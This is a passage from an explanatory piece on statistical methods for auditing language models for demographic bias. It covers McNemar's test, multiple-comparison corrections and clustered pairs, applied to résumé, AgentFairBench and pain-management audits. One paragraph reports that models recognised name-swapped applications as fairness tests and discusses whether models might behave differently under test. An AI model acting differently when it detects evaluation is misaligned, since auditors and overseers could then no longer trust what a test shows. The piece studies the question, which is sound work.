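The continuity correction changes the numerator to (|b − c| − 1)² and raises the p-value to 0.026. In simulations reported in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the corrected test's false positive rate was too far below the intended 5%, while the uncorrected test's rate was close to 5% and sometimes slightly above it.

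### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied McNemar's test to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and built four pairs of résumés for each. The two résumés in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one résumé at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The last column of this table applies the uncorrected formula to their counts for six of the models:

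| Model | Only white-named version advanced | Only Black-named version advanced | White rate minus Black rate | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | −12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 points | −5.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 points | −6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 points | −2.0 |
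| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points | −0.8 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names at the 5% level. Seven of those nine results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0036. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In a parallel test of sex on 13 models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the other 12 favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

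Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training explain it, but the older generation consists of a single model. They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the 1.6 percentage points found in a large field experiment on US employers. That comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 91% of applicants. A white name therefore raised the chance of a "yes" by only about 2% in relative terms, compared with 50% in the 2004 study. All 14 models would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

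Like any CMH test, McNemar's test can miss gaps that run in opposite directions and cancel out. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two versions in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but these pairs split almost evenly between the two directions (1,382 and 1,421). The model could have reacted to names haphazardly, or it could have favoured white names for some jobs and Black names for others. Running the test separately for each occupation would help to distinguish these explanations.

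### AgentFairBench

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models on job applications, loans and emergency-room cases. They presented each invented profile under six names, one for each combination of male or female with white, Black or Hispanic. They also varied the prompt, for example by asking the model to decide directly, to reason first or to imagine a panel discussion. This produced 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt, called cells.

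In one cell, Anthropic's Sonnet model, deciding directly on job candidates, advanced 50.0% of those with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. These were the lowest and highest rates of any group, and their ratio was 0.774, below the four-fifths threshold. Each rate came from 48 decisions (24 profiles, each run twice), of which 24 and 31 were favorable. One more favorable decision for a candidate with a white male name would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

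The main significance test shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the groups' average model scores were at least as far apart as in the actual data. Shuffling within profiles follows the same logic as an exact CMH test with profiles as strata. Morla and colleagues then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. Four cells remained significant, all in hiring, including the one below the four-fifths line. Candidates with white male names had the lowest average score in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale.

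The number of significant cells depended on how Morla and colleagues counted the tests. They originally planned to include overlapping versions of the same hiring data in the correction, which would have left six significant cells. A stricter correction would have left three.

An earlier draft of their study overstated the disparities because it compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups with the gap between two runs of an identical prompt. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart on average than two random numbers are. For normally distributed scores, the ratio of these average gaps is about 2.25 even if names have no effect, and the draft had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as bias. The correct baseline is the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six runs of an identical prompt.

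### Rating, ranking and the order of the list

In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency care. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using AgentFairBench profiles and 40 names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

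The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and another group survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. On a five-point scale, models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher, about half the difference in the charity benchmark. When models ranked candidates, the one listed first in the prompt gained 0.11 positions on average, about twice the largest demographic effect. The data did not establish that those two effects differed, so the safe conclusion is that the order of the list mattered about as much as the names.

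Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reached a false conclusion in their own experiment because of confounding. In a check on the wording of the prompt, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but those names had appeared on weaker applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

### Pain ratings and opioids

Doctors in the United States have often undertreated pain in minority patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models do the same. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The models assessed six cases that Young and Matthews had drafted with a language model's help and 50 that a clinician had written. The patient's race and sex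 varied across eight combinations. Some prompts stated the race and sex, and others only implied them.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. Six were significant after a separate correction within their own configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. One model, for example, offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

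The evidence against a gap is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid recommendations. On the clinician's cases, Young and Matthews ruled out differences of more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. But in their first study, which had only six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often strong opioids were recommended.

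The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. In the clinician's cases that stated race and sex, one model recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6% of responses and another in 93%. A hospital could therefore pass a fairness audit with either model, but the care its patients received could differ greatly depending on which one it used.

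### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement is about statistical significance. All four audits found at least a slight tilt in favour of Black names or patients, or against white men, in recent models, but they differ in how small a tilt they could detect. Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect gaps well under one percentage point. AgentFairBench had 24 hiring profiles, and its main test had only about a two-thirds chance of detecting a group's disadvantage of half the model's run-to-run standard deviation.

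Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in three of the audits. Gao and colleagues found a highly significant gap of 0.7 percentage points in favour of Black names, while AgentFairBench and the pain audit found no significant gap. These results are compatible because a gap of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about one decision in 140.

The audits also differed in the outputs requested from the models and in the number of tests corrected for. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models, which could hide a bias in one of them, whereas Gao and colleagues tested each model separately. The only clear conflict in the direction of the results comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, which the other three audits did not include.

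Random variation also complicates the comparisons. Morla and colleagues found that their main model, Haiku, gave a different score on about two-thirds of repeated identical requests. Young and Matthews found that changing a patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt. A high share of pairs with different answers is therefore weak evidence of bias. McNemar's test instead compares b with c, the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction, and random changes should add to both equally.

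### When pairs are not independent

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but auditors often reuse a template. If a model tends to decide against a particular combination of name and job history, it may make the same decision in every pair built from that template. The standard error is then too small and the p-value too low.

*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjustment by Durkalski and colleagues for pairs that come in clusters. For each cluster k, the analyst subtracts c from b and divides by the number of pairs in the cluster:

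d_k = (b_k − c_k) / n_k

adjusted statistic = (sum of d_k)² / (sum of d_k²).

With one pair per cluster, the adjusted statistic reduces to McNemar's. Suppose the 200 pairs in the earlier example came from 50 templates with four pairs each. In six templates, all four pairs favoured the white name. In two others, all four favoured the Black name, and in one more, two pairs favoured the Black name and two agreed. The totals are still 24 and 10, but the adjusted statistic is (6 − 2 − 0.5)² / (6 + 2 + 0.25) = 1.48. The p-value rises from 0.016 to about 0.22 because the 34 informative pairs come from only nine templates.

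Other methods make similar repairs:

- A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole templates at random and recalculates the gap each time.
- Generalised estimating equations fit a regression while allowing for correlation within a template.
- Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two matched versions. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* uses it to compare five language models on the same 100 questions.

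Young and Matthews averaged the differences within each medical case and used the case as the unit of analysis. With six cases, the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.031 however many times they ran each prompt, so no result from those cases could remain significant after correction for seven comparisons.

Clustering by advertisement made almost no difference to the confidence interval in the résumé audit. Gao and colleagues resampled whole job advertisements and got a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. A calculation from b and c that treats all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval. But resampling advertisements does not account for the reuse of names across them. If a few names on the list draw unusual reactions, adding more advertisements makes the estimate more precise but no more representative of other names.

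In the pain audit, a small model, Gemma 3 12B, rated white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the model would have seemed to favour every other group.

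### What the model is reacting to

An audit that uses many names still measures the model's reaction to everything a name suggests. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate their 30 names. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged Black-coded names to be lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and white-coded names in none. In 95% of ratings, they assumed that people with Hispanic-coded names were born abroad. A gap could therefore reflect class or immigration status as well as race. To separate race from class, an auditor would need names that differ in race but not in perceived status.

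A model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names of different races, and later asked the purpose of the request. In their own words, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but they volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time when the applications differed in quality. The models ranked the four otherwise identical candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference. Showing one application at a time makes the comparison less obvious, though a model might still behave differently with a real employer's data.

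Some auditors now use language models to write the applications. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) describes one such method, developed mainly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues warn that a model asked to add a cue for age or disability might also make the candidate sound more or less qualified. To reduce this risk, they first generate a neutral résumé and then add the cue in a separate step. Using a script to swap a name is safer because every other word stays the same.

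Invented profiles are also a poor guide to selection rates in a real applicant pool. AgentFairBench's 24 hiring profiles include eight strong candidates, ten borderline ones and six weak ones. Suppose a model advances every strong candidate and no weak ones, but advances borderline candidates 40% of the time with one group's names and 60% with another's. The ratio of the groups' overall selection rates would be 0.86, but it would be 0.67 if the audit used only borderline profiles. The model treats borderline candidates the same way in both cases, yet only the second ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold. Morla and colleagues therefore call their result a screening statistic, not a finding of adverse impact.

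### Causation and disparate impact

Stratifying observational data can account only for recorded factors. In a paired audit, the auditor controls the whole application, so no hidden difference in qualifications can explain a gap. If the gap is larger than chance would produce, the change of name caused it. This is strong evidence of disparate treatment by the model in the tested setting, although the cause may be the name's class associations rather than race itself.

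An audit provides causal evidence only about what the auditor varied. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 fictitious applications to 9,220 advertisements, with names and qualifications assigned at random within each one. Employers called back Black men less often than white men, by 5.1 percentage points for management jobs and 1.7 for office and administrative jobs. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the gap within each type of job, but it does not explain why the gap is larger in management, because the two types of job differ in many ways. Similarly, the résumé audit of language models can show that a name changed a model's decision, but not that a change in training caused the difference between older and newer models.

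A paired audit also misses disparate impact that comes from real differences between applicants. Suppose a screening tool rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year and advances everyone else. If 30% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have such a gap, the tool advances 70% of the women and 90% of the men, a ratio of 0.78. Changing the name on a résumé would not change the tool's decision, so b and c would both be zero and McNemar's test would have no discordant pairs to analyze. A paired audit would have missed the disparate impact of Duke Power's diploma requirement in *Griggs* for the same reason.

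An auditor needs the tool's decisions on real applicants to detect this kind of disparity. A CMH test stratified by job opening would then show the gap between women and men, but stratifying by time out of work would remove it.
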